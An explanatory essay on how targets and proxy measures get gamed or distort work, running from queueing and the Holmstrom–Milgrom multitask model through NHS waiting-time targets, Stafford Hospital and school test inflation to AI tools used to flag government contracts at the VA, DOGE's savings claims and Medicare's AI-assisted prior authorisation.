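
Slack can also conceal the waste that Ohno wanted to remove. If a factory keeps a week's stock between two machines, the first machine can make faulty parts for days before anyone at the second tries to use one. With an hour's stock, the fault shows up the same morning. A Toyota spokesman told Shirouzu that low inventories were meant to make the company sensitive to inefficiencies and risks, and called the chip stock "a classic lean solution". On this view, running with little stock helped Toyota find the few places where it needed more.

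The queueing formula also gives some reason to resist managers who defend all their idle capacity as a precaution. Cutting the clerk's utilisation from 95 to 85 per cent shortens the average wait by more than 13 service times, while cutting it from 80 to 70 per cent shortens it by fewer than 2. Each addition of idle capacity helps less than the last, and at some point the idle time costs more than the waiting it prevents.

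Stocks can also harm people outside the organisation that holds them. *Global auto parts makers camp out in Korea* (Chea, 2026) quotes an S&P Global warning that panic buying of memory chips could disrupt car production and create an "artificial shortage". A carmaker that buys six months of chips during a shortage protects itself partly by leaving fewer for its rivals.

In *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) surveyed 264 departments in two multinational companies and found that those with a moderate amount of slack reported the most innovation. They measured slack by asking managers how much output would fall if the department lost 10 per cent of its staff time or its budget. They argue that too little slack leaves people no room for experiments that might fail, while too much makes them less careful about which projects they continue.

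The survey measured each department once and relied on managers' own judgements, so it cannot establish that changing slack would change innovation. It also does not give a percentage that another company could copy. Managers who expect cuts have a reason to answer the 10 per cent question dishonestly, because admitting that their department could manage with less may lead to a smaller budget.

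## How people respond to a target

A manager who hides spare capacity when asked about it has guessed how the company will use the answer. But most responses to a target don't require deception. People can move their effort to the work the target measures.

### Paying for one task out of two

The standard model of this choice is in the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They began with an American dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. The opponents thought a fixed salary would be better.

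In a simple version of the model, a teacher spends *t*₁ hours a week on tested skills and *t*₂ hours on encouraging curiosity, which nobody can measure. The teacher's pay is

pay = *b* + *a* × *t*₁

where *b* is a salary and *a* is a bonus for each hour of work on tested skills, which the test is assumed to reveal exactly. Both kinds of work are equally tiring. The teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week but wants extra money for anything beyond that.

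Without a bonus, the teacher works 40 hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the school can ask for 20 on tested skills and 20 on curiosity. With even a small bonus, an hour on tested skills earns *a*, while an equally tiring hour on curiosity earns nothing. The teacher therefore puts every hour into tested skills, and *t*₂ falls to zero, as in the theorem on omitted goods.

Suppose that pupils need both kinds of teaching, so that the value of the work is *t*₁ × *t*₂. Under the salary, the work is worth 20 × 20 = 400. If the bonus leads the teacher to work 50 hours, the work is worth 50 × 0 = 0. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1, a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential, as it is here, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

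In practice a teacher who gets tired of drilling will still do some of the other work. The best bonus for a worker who doesn't mind risk is then

*a* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *d* is how many hours of unmeasured work each extra measured hour displaces. If another hour of drilling is worth £10 and displaces half an hour of discussion worth £12 an hour, the bonus should be £4. If it displaces nine-tenths of an hour, the formula gives −£0.80, so the school should not pay a bonus at all. The two tasks can also help each other. If preparing a basic lesson makes the discussion easier to run, *d* is negative and the bonus should be more than £10.

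The case for weak incentives depends on people willingly doing some unmeasured work. A teacher who did nothing without a bonus would do nothing on a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that workers enjoy their jobs up to a point.

They also point to fast-food chains. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. The model attributes the difference to ownership. A franchisee who neglects the long-term value of the business bears the loss, but an employed manager with the same incentive could raise this year's sales and leave the loss to the company.

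### Waiting times in English hospitals

The English National Health Service (NHS) used strong incentives. From 2001 the government gave each hospital trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, a rating of zero to three stars. The rating combined about 50 targets and indicators, but it depended mainly on a few key targets, most of them for waiting times. Critics called the system "targets and terror". Six of the 12 chief executives whose trusts got no stars in the first year lost their jobs.

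The government lowered the longest permitted wait for planned treatment in steps, from 18 months in March 2001 to six months by December 2005. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that the official figures improved quickly. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for admission, compared with 10 per cent of the waiting list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. In accident and emergency (A&E) departments, the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004.

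Ambulance services had several standards at once, and only some affected the rating. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, counted how many of the 31 or 32 services met each standard.

| Standard | Role in the star rating | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
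| 95% of those calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target, dropped in April 2004 | 13 | 7 (April–September) |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

The services improved most on the standard that could lose them their stars, and not at all on the one that had no effect on their stars. Less urgent patients could still lose out years later. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that there was no target for people whose need was not immediate, and that some of them waited several hours.

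Some of the reported improvement was false. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times, often changing a time just over eight minutes to one just under. The share of emergency calls that a service classed as life-threatening ranged from below 10 per cent to above 50 per cent, so services were not all measuring the same thing. But Bevan and Hamblin report that the largest corrections raised reported performance by at most 6 per cent, compared with a total improvement of up to 20 per cent.

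Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals also gamed their targets by cancelling operations and bringing in extra staff while the government measured A&E waits. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering the building. Some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, because patients were supposed to get a bed within 12 hours of emergency admission. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96 per cent of A&E patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had.

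The worst harm came when one large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and Bevan and Hood think that number is probably an underestimate.

Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Economists have since answered much of that question by comparing England with Scotland, which shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt the target regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues found in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008) that the targets reduced the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. Hospitals treated more planned patients without treating fewer emergencies. Managers did take some patients off the lists, temporarily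 or permanently, but the researchers found no sign that this harmed patients' health.

In their companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues show that the comparison depends on whether published or unpublished figures are used, though long waits fell relative to Scotland with either set. A seminar summary from the Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2016) reports that the share of patients waiting more than six months improved by about 6 or 7 percentage points, and that mortality and readmission rates did not get worse. But those rates would not have captured loss of sight, which was the harm at the eye clinic.

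The four-hour target for A&E may have saved lives. It required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours, later 95 per cent (NBER, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*). Many patients left just before the deadline, a pattern that Bevan and Hood had listed among the signs of gaming. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used this bunching to estimate the target's effects. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department, and their mortality fell by 14 per cent. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, which cost money. According to IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the cost per year of healthy life was broadly in line with the £20,000 to £30,000 that the NHS uses when deciding which treatments to fund.

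So the targets produced real gains, some false reporting and at least one serious loss that no target covered. In the debate paper *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) answered no, although he had helped document the gaming. Bevan and Hamblin argue that a system nobody has an incentive to game would probably have no influence either. Their argument has some support from Wales, which adopted the same eight-minute ambulance target without star ratings, missed it, and responded by lowering it to 65 per cent and then 60.

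### Savings and care at Stafford Hospital

The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran Stafford Hospital, was trying to meet financial targets as well as waiting-time targets. It wanted to become a foundation trust, which would give it more independence but required it to show that its finances were sound. In 2006–07 the board set out to save £10 million, about 8 per cent of turnover, and cut more than 150 posts at a hospital that was already short of nurses. The trust gained foundation status in February 2008.

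In 2013, a public inquiry chaired by the barrister Robert Francis reported on the care of patients between 2005 and 2009. Staff had left people in soiled bedclothes, put water out of their reach and failed to help those who could not feed themselves. In A&E, untrained staff had decided how urgently new arrivals needed treatment. The accounts recorded the time nurses spent helping patients drink as a cost, but did not record that patients went thirsty without that help.

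Francis mainly blamed the board, which had not listened to patients and staff and had tolerated poor standards. He concluded that the board failed partly because it put waiting-time targets, financial balance and foundation status ahead of acceptable care. The targets alone do not explain the failure, because other English hospitals faced the same ones without failing so badly. Newspapers reported between 400 and 1,200 extra deaths, but Francis had warned in an earlier inquiry that the mortality statistics could not support any particular number.

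### Rising scores on one test

In schools, researchers can check more cleanly whether a rising measure reflects a real improvement by giving pupils a different test of the same subject. Daniel Koretz and colleagues did this in a large American school district and presented the results in 1991. The district had replaced its standard achievement test with a competing one four years earlier. Average third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year at the switch, then climbed back over the next few years.

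The researchers gave the old test to randomly chosen classes that had not prepared for it. These pupils scored about half a school year lower than the district did on the new test. Both tests were supposed to measure the same mathematics, so most of the apparent recovery was specific to the new test. Random selection makes it unlikely that these classes were simply weaker. The pressure on teachers came mainly from publicity rather than formal penalties, so scores can become inflated even when a school pays no bonuses.

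### Rats, cobras and nails

Popular accounts of bad targets often rely on three stories, and the evidence for them is uneven. The story about rats in Hanoi is true. In 1902 the French colonial government offered residents a cent for each rat's tail. Officials then began to see live rats without tails, which could go on breeding, and discovered that people were raising rats for the bounty. The historian Michael Vann found the episode in the colonial archives and published an account in 2003.

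In the cobra story, the British government in Delhi offers a bounty for dead cobras, people breed them, and when the government stops paying, the breeders release their snakes. The German economist Horst Siebert made the story famous by naming a book after it in 2001. British officials in India did pay rewards for killing venomous snakes, but there seems to be no known contemporary record of the Delhi episode, so it is best treated as a legend.

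Campbell's account of a Soviet nail factory that made giant nails and then tiny ones probably comes mostly from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which showed a factory fulfilling its plan with a single enormous nail. The cartoon exaggerated a real problem. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because their plans measured output in tonnes.

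Bevan and Hood cite better evidence on Soviet industry, including research by the economist Alec Nove. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible director would exceed the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. Factories also neglected quality, which planners found hard to measure. These habits lasted for decades and shaped Soviet production more than any single absurd product did.

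### When the measure becomes the goal

The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example knows that curiosity matters but neglects it for money. In *surrogation*, by contrast, people lose sight of the difference between the measure and what it was meant to represent. A manager whose job is to increase customer satisfaction may come to treat the survey score as satisfaction itself.

The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler introduced the term "surrogation" in 2012. In their experiments, paying people according to a measure made them more likely to treat it as the strategy. The effect persisted after the researchers removed the payment, and even when maximising the measure would have cost participants money. It was weaker when pay depended on several measures of the same strategy. In later experiments, Tayler and other colleagues found that showing managers a measure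 could be enough to cause the effect.

This weakens the case for a fixed salary as a cure. Without a bonus, a worker who neglected the unmeasured task only for the money has no reason to keep neglecting it, but a worker who now believes that the score is the task may carry on as before. Jeremiah Bentley, another accounting researcher, suggests how such a belief can form. People who distort their decisions to earn a bonus may persuade themselves that the measure produces the result, which is more comfortable than admitting the conflict. When Bentley let participants write explanations of their decisions, they distorted those decisions less and were less prone to surrogation.

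Surrogation is sometimes deliberate. In interviews with 27 managers, researchers found that executives designed performance dashboards so that the managers below them would treat the figures as the strategy. This may work well if the figures are good, because most employees don't have time to reconsider the company's purpose before each decision.

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes a broader change. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still unformed values meets a simplified version of them, usually from an institution, and that version takes over their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances. His examples include John and Shelley, who wore step-counting wristbands on a long European holiday with a relative of his and refused to go to the opera because it did not involve enough steps.

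A person can use a step count without being captured by it, as long as they sometimes ask whether it is making them healthier and drop it if it isn't. Nguyen also describes a less obvious form, *application capture*, in which people describe their values as they did before but judge their success by the metric. For example, an academic may sincerely say she wants to understand the world, but judge an article's success by its citation count.

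Nguyen's main case is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, some schools specialised in academic research, some in corporate law and others in serving poor communities. Most later abandoned these missions to improve their position, because schools that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants. Nguyen treats the administrators as people responding to incentives, as in the multitask problem. He thinks many prospective students were captured, because they came to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake instead of working out what kind of legal education they wanted.

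Nguyen accepts that people often choose this and gain from it. A clear score motivates them and makes their decisions easy to explain to others. The drawback is that they stop adjusting their values to their own lives. Institutions need measures that work for thousands of people at once, so they favour whatever is easy to count and compare.

In a 2026 reply, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but argues that distortion alone does not show harm, because every proxy distorts. The practical question is whether pursuing the proxy leads to worse results, so Neth measures two kinds of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is how far the result falls short of the best available outcome, and *actual proxy loss* is how far it falls below the starting point.

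In the earlier example of the clinic with four services, true value starts at 16 and could reach 20, but it falls to 14.1 when the manager maximises the proxy. The ideal loss is therefore 5.9 (20 minus 14.1) and the actual loss is 1.9 (16 minus 14.1). Working out and pursuing the true objective would be better than maximising the proxy if doing so used up less than 5.9 units of value. It would be better than leaving the clinic alone only if it used up less than 4 units, the most that true value can rise from its starting level.

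Neth thinks this partly vindicates Nguyen, since it explains why value capture is often bad. It also allows for harmless cases. Someone who walks a little more because of a wristband has probably lost nothing, while John and Shelley pursued the same measure so far that they gave up evenings with their friends.

The two accounts are harder to combine when a person's values are still forming. Neth's calculation compares outcomes using a fixed true objective, but Nguyen's definition includes people who adopt a metric before they have worked out what they care about. A student who used the rankings as a guide at 21 may be satisfied with the school she chose, and nobody can say what she would have wanted if she had never seen them.

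## AI systems told to find waste in government spending

The hospital managers who cancelled follow-up eye appointments could have asked a doctor what the appointments were for, but a language model searching for waste has only its training, its instructions and the documents it is given. In March 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans, began using such a model to help sort its contracts.

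### How the "munchable" tool worked

In late February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer whom DOGE had recruited to work at VA, thought VA had too many contracts, about 90,000, to review by hand. VA later put the number at 76,000. Lavingia had no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of a tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. The tool labelled contracts that VA could supposedly do without as "MUNCHABLE". ProPublica obtained the code and the contracts it had flagged, and showed them to half a dozen specialists in AI and government purchasing, who all called the code flawed.

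The tool ran each contract through a language model twice, first to extract facts such as the contract number and total value, then to classify the contract as "munchable" or not. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which in these contracts contained little beyond summary information. OpenAI already had models that could accept more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that VA had under contract.

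In its first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It had sometimes picked an irrelevant number off the page or been given an outdated version of the contract. A public database already held the correct values. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said that VA staff later corrected them.

For the second pass, Lavingia mainly instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. ProPublica analysed the prompts and found that he had not defined several of the terms the model needed, including "core medical/benefits" and "necessary consultant". He asked the model to consider whether prices were reasonable but gave it no information about normal prices. He also told it to flag work that VA's own staff could easily do. Nearly every justification the model wrote included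 some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and a third of them included the claim that VA could do the work itself.

"Direct patient care" was a proxy for what veterans need from the department, and it left out support services. The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices, describing the service in one case as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also flagged a core part of VA's purchasing system and many contracts for audits and legal compliance. It described the work under one of these contracts as essential to accurate medical records and billing, but still flagged it as an administrative "soft service".

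The inflated contract values were the model's mistakes, but it described the internet contract accurately, because an internet connection does not treat patients. Lavingia had asked how close each service was to the patient, when VA needed to know what would happen to patients if the service stopped. This was an error in the specification, and giving the model the whole contract would not have fixed it. A more capable model might have inferred that nobody wanted to disconnect the offices, but only by departing from the test in its instructions.

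Another contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves. The first pass returned "not found" for every field. The model still flagged the contract, "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices that must be maintained and inspected. The model had applied the residual sense of waste, treating the contract as waste unless a few pages of text proved otherwise. An instruction to pass any contract with missing information to a person would have caught this one.

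The short extracts also kept some contracts from being flagged. Lavingia had told the model to flag anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, but it flagged very few contracts for this reason. Purchasing specialists told ProPublica that such details rarely appear in a contract's first few pages.

One part of the prompt corrected mistakes from earlier versions. Lavingia thought he had probably added it after a colleague at DOGE complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that all the corrections concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Corrections of this kind can only make a tool flag more contracts. If nobody also checks the flagged contracts for useful ones, the list will seem to improve with each revision, because the only errors anyone counts are becoming rarer.

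Following the instruction to flag work that VA could do itself, the model flagged more than 500 contracts, even though VA had a hiring freeze and the administration wanted to cut about 80,000 of VA's nearly 500,000 staff. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies governments' use of AI, pointed out that contractors often do such work more cheaply and that bringing it in-house could take staff away from patients. Lavingia agreed that some of the jobs might be better left to contractors.

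Lavingia published a version of the code in late March. Some VA contractors then wrote to ask how to keep their contracts, or why they had lost them. He saw this as a benefit of openness. Publishing the code would also have made the tool easy to game, since a company could have put the words "direct patient care" on the first page of its next contract.

### From flags to cancellations

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, but Lavingia said the department ended none of them without human review. He gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. VA described a multi-level review in which career staff could stop a cancellation if they thought it would harm services, according to ExecutiveGov (2025).

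By June 2025 ProPublica had found at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged and VA had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine that researchers used to develop cancer treatments. Another, described in a ProPublica follow-up, paid Columbia University to analyse blood samples for a VA research project. VA was also working from other lists, so the overlap does not show that the tool caused these cancellations.

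Many of the cancellations came before the tool existed. On 21 February 2025, VA officials were told to review 1,049 contract actions in less than 11 hours, and some offices missed the deadline. Four days later, DOGE representatives and senior VA advisers told the officials to end the contracts anyway, Military Times reported. That morning the VA secretary, Doug Collins, announced nearly $2 billion in cancellations and gave consultants' PowerPoint slides as an example of what the department would stop buying. Within two hours the acting head of VA's health service emailed senior officials, identified more than 100 of the cuts as threats to clinical trials, cancer treatment or suicide prevention, and asked them to reconsider. VA then stopped all the terminations in progress, according to The Spokesman-Review.

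The February list also included contracts to inspect medical equipment. According to ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities*, VA staff may not use certain machines without an annual inspection, and contractors carry out some of these inspections. A machine would still have worked after the contract ended, but the hospital could not have used it once its inspection was overdue. People with only a few hours for the review made the same kind of mistake that the tool later made with the ceiling lifts.

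In early March, two weeks before Lavingia arrived, VA announced that it was ending 585 contracts worth about $1.8 billion after reviewing nearly 2,000, as Audacy's *VA set to cancel $1.8B in non-mission critical or duplicative contracts* reported. Staff sometimes had little chance to argue for keeping a contract. One internal email from before the AI analysis limited each justification to 255 characters, or about two sentences.

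Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked VA's inspector general to investigate. Their request, published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, covered the use of AI and asked which contracts on Lavingia's list VA had ended. The inspector general reported in September 2026 on 2,210 contract actions. VA had ended 435 of them, ended and later reinstated another 100, and never ended the other 1,675. This total is separate from the similar number of contracts the tool flagged, and the findings Military Times describes do not link individual cancellations to the tool.

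VA reversed nearly one in five of its terminations. One reinstated contract paid for checks on invoices from companies that perform medical disability examinations. VA ended it in February 2025 and reinstated it about six months later. An organisation usually needs to check its bills to reduce waste, but this work is not direct patient care.

The 435 contract actions that VA did end had a combined value of about $1.1 billion. In May 2025 the department had told Congress it had ended 446, worth $120.9 billion. *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) reported at the time that one contract on that list, worth about $85 million, was listed at $44.8 billion. The inspector general found that none of the 16 contract actions listed at $1 billion or more was worth over $150 million. A VA contracting official blamed a dashboard that had miscalculated the values, and another official said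 some employees had misunderstood purchasing terms.

| List VA sent to Congress | Contract actions listed | Value given | Ended | Ended, then reinstated | Never ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 446 | $120.9 billion | 357 | 11 | 78 |
| July 2025 | 1,664 | over $1.4 billion | 349 | 17 | 1,298 |

VA had said the July list included contracts it was still in the process of ending. The contracts it never ended included 974 for supplies, such as prosthetics, surgical implants and wheelchair ramps.

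The audit also supports part of VA's defence. The department had procedures for reviewing contracts before ending them, and its contracting officials generally complied with federal purchasing rules. *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reported the same finding on compliance. The number of contracts proposed for termination fell as the reviews continued, so the reviewers evidently kept some. Of the 435 contract actions VA ended, 375 were for consulting, mostly in management and communications. The inspector general made no recommendations.

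A VA spokesperson told Military Times that the cancellations "had no negative impact whatsoever on VA care and benefits". The large share of consulting contracts makes this claim more believable than it would have been for the original February list. But the finding on compliance does not confirm it, because officials can follow every rule and still end a useful contract. Blumenthal took the audit as proof that VA had ignored the effect on veterans, which also goes beyond the reported findings. Some losses would take years to show. If researchers lose the use of a gene sequencer, this year's figures on care will not show the harm to patients who might have benefited from their work.

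### Claimed savings as a second proxy

The same VA spokesperson said the cancellations had saved more than $1 billion. The inspector general's $1.1 billion figure was the contracts' total value over their full terms, including money VA had already paid. VA had also agreed to pay about $10.6 million to settle 117 terminations and had settled another 150 at no cost. The remaining 168 had no completed settlement.

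Measuring a campaign against waste by its savings adds a second proxy. Distance from patient care stood in for waste when VA chose what to cut, and claimed savings then stood in for the amount of waste the government had removed. DOGE published its claims on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. By July 2026 the page showed about $110 billion in savings from contracts, grants and leases, of which $61 billion came from contracts. It gave this formula:

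claimed saving = total value of the contract − amount already obligated

An agency *obligates* money when it legally commits the money to a contractor. A contract's total value is the most that the agency could spend, including optional extensions that it may never use. Suppose a contract has a total value of $10 million, the agency has obligated $2 million, and it would eventually have spent $5 million. The formula counts ending the contract as a saving of $8 million, but the agency avoids only $3 million of spending. If it then pays another company $2.5 million for the same work, it saves $500,000, minus any settlement with the first company.

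The formula gives the largest savings for contracts with high limits that agencies have barely used. Ending a contract with a limit of $1 billion and no orders would count as $1 billion saved, even if nobody had planned to order anything. An official who wanted to raise the total quickly would look for contracts like that, and have less reason to look for expensive services that the government was buying but did not need.

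GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) compared the page with federal purchasing records. DOGE listed 13,476 contracts as terminated, but GAO found no termination for 2,503 of them, which accounted for $27.4 billion of the claimed savings. Some of these records may be out of date, because staff cuts at the US Agency for International Development left several thousand terminations unrecorded. GAO could confirm that DOGE had followed its own formula for only 27.5 per cent of the claimed contract savings.

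GAO also examined in detail 21 defence and health department contracts on which DOGE had claimed $7.5 billion in savings. It found that the agencies had withdrawn $77.8 million from the contracts, about 1 per cent of the claim, and had lowered some spending limits, which might prevent future costs. GAO did not choose the sample to represent the whole list, so the 1 per cent does not apply to all $61 billion.

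The largest error in the sample that GAO could settle completely concerned a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical sites. DOGE's entry gave a total value of about $1.83 billion, of which the agency had obligated $62 million, according to Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion* (2026). DOGE claimed $1.76 billion in savings, roughly the difference between the two figures. DOGE agreed to leave the contract alone after officials explained what the contractor did, but the claim stayed on the page for more than a year afterwards.

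In another case, DOGE claimed more than $28 million in savings from reducing an Air Force contract to modernise a financial system. The Air Force then extended the contract by six months and, without competition, gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract to complete the same work. A senior contracting official told GAO that this approach can raise costs, partly because the company can negotiate higher rates.

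The Wall of Receipts also omitted real savings. The health department withdrew about $50 million from a contract for access to COVID-19 tests shortly before the contract expired, and DOGE claimed nothing for it. That contract appears to account for most of the $77.8 million GAO found in its sample. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions, so GAO could not establish how the errors arose. GAO's evidence shows that the total was unreliable, but not that anyone selected contracts to inflate it.

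The Department of Homeland Security published an estimate that it could avoid up to $10.5 billion in costs by ending contracts in 2025. It chose them more carefully than the VA tool did. The department's agencies reviewed more than 17,000 contracts themselves and sorted them into "mission critical", "mission essential" and "other". The definition of "mission essential" included "appropriate enabling functions", so a reviewer could put a contract for internet service in that category.

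Some of the cuts also had clear reasons. The Federal Emergency Management Agency reduced a contract for post-storm housing support in North Carolina because the work had stabilised, and it recovered $8.4 million. The border agency ended a contract for staff to process migrants at a site in Texas after closing the tents where those staff worked.

The $10.5 billion was still a poor measure of what the department had saved. In its September 2026 report, GAO found that nearly $10 billion of it came from ending 30 ten-year contracts for information technology. That was the most the department could have spent under them, and it still needed computers. The department wrote in its termination notice that it could buy what it needed through government-wide contracts. In the 2025 fiscal year, it committed more than $1.7 billion through those contracts. At that rate, its replacement spending would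 pass $10 billion in the sixth year.

The department may still save some money if the other contracts are cheaper. GAO concluded only that the savings would be smaller than estimated and that the effect on future costs was unknown.

Separately, GAO counted 438 terminated contracts and orders. By March 2026 the department had withdrawn $249 million from them but added $157 million for settlements and continuing work, a net reduction of $92 million. This figure is not directly comparable with the $10.5 billion, because GAO's count excluded framework contracts like the 30 for information technology. But it shows how much smaller a saving can look after subtracting the spending that follows a cancellation.

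### Prior authorisation in Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, began a more limited search for waste in January 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is a six-year trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It uses *prior authorisation*, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Private insurers often require this, but traditional Medicare rarely did before the trial. Six technology companies, one for each state, now use AI to help review the requests.

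The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose 13 types of service that it considers vulnerable to fraud and waste and that research has "shown to have little to no clinical, evidence-based benefit", according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026). They include steroid injections into the spine for pain, implants that stimulate nerves, and skin substitutes for covering wounds.

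A treatment that does little for most patients may still help some, so the companies have to judge each request individually, comparing it with Medicare's existing coverage rules. In practice, WISeR counts a treatment as waste if the paperwork does not show that it meets those rules. This test is much clearer than "direct patient care", and doctors can read the rules in advance. But a request for a treatment the patient needs can still fail if the clinic sends the wrong form.

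CMS pays the companies "a percentage of the savings associated with averted wasteful, inappropriate care", as quoted in Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. A company therefore earns more when it prevents more treatment that CMS accepts as wasteful. CMS has said it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high rates of appeal, to discourage wrongful refusals.

Whether such a penalty works depends on how many patients appeal. Suppose a company receives 10 per cent of the savings, each treatment costs $1,000, and the company pays $500 whenever an appeal overturns a refusal. If one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals and wins, the company earns $900 and pays $500 for every ten wrongful refusals, so it profits from its mistakes. If two in ten win, it earns $800 and pays $1,000, so it loses money. Wrongful refusals are more profitable when patients are too ill or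 tired to appeal, unless CMS also checks refusals that nobody has appealed.

As another safeguard, CMS requires a licensed clinician, rather than AI, to make the final decision to refuse payment. The model excludes emergencies, inpatient-only services, and treatments that could put the patient at substantial risk if delayed. Doctors whose requests nearly always succeed may earn a "gold card" that exempts them from review. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that the clinicians are enough protection, because busy people tend to accept a computer's recommendation, which is known as *automation bias*.

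Defenders of the model can point to a real problem in traditional Medicare, which pays for each service, so doctors and manufacturers earn more by providing more. For example, the health research organisation KFF found that average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent in 2024 on the services that WISeR covers.

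The health department's inspector general warned of possible fraud and abuse after spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700 per cent in two years. Unnecessary treatment can also hurt patients, and Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, argues that the reviews protect them from "unscrupulous" doctors. According to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Abe Sutton, the official in charge of the trial, said it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

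The case is strongest for skin substitutes and does not necessarily extend to the other services on the list. Rising prices are also a different problem from unnecessary treatment, and Medicare could address them by paying less for each treatment.

The first months brought delays in all six states. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the programme, reports an Ohio urology executive's estimate that requests took two weeks, although the model's limit was 72 hours. In Texas, officials estimated that 62 per cent of requests succeeded the first time. Some of the other 38 per cent may only have lacked a document, so the figure does not show that those requests were wasteful or that Cohere Health, the company handling them, was wrong to question them. Cohere says that it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care.

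Through a lawsuit, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records showing that CMS had contacted at least four of the six companies within three months to request information or plans for correcting problems. Fu reported in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that doctors in Washington state described repeated refusals and appeals lasting weeks. GAO also determined in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it.

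Some of the burden falls on people whose time Medicare does not pay for. CBS News describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for back injections. In early 2026 he arrived to find that he now needed approval. He had to return about a month later for the injection, which meant ten hours of driving instead of five. When the clinic asked him to come a third time to fill in a form, he didn't go. If patients like him give up on later treatment, Medicare spends less, whether or not they needed the treatment.

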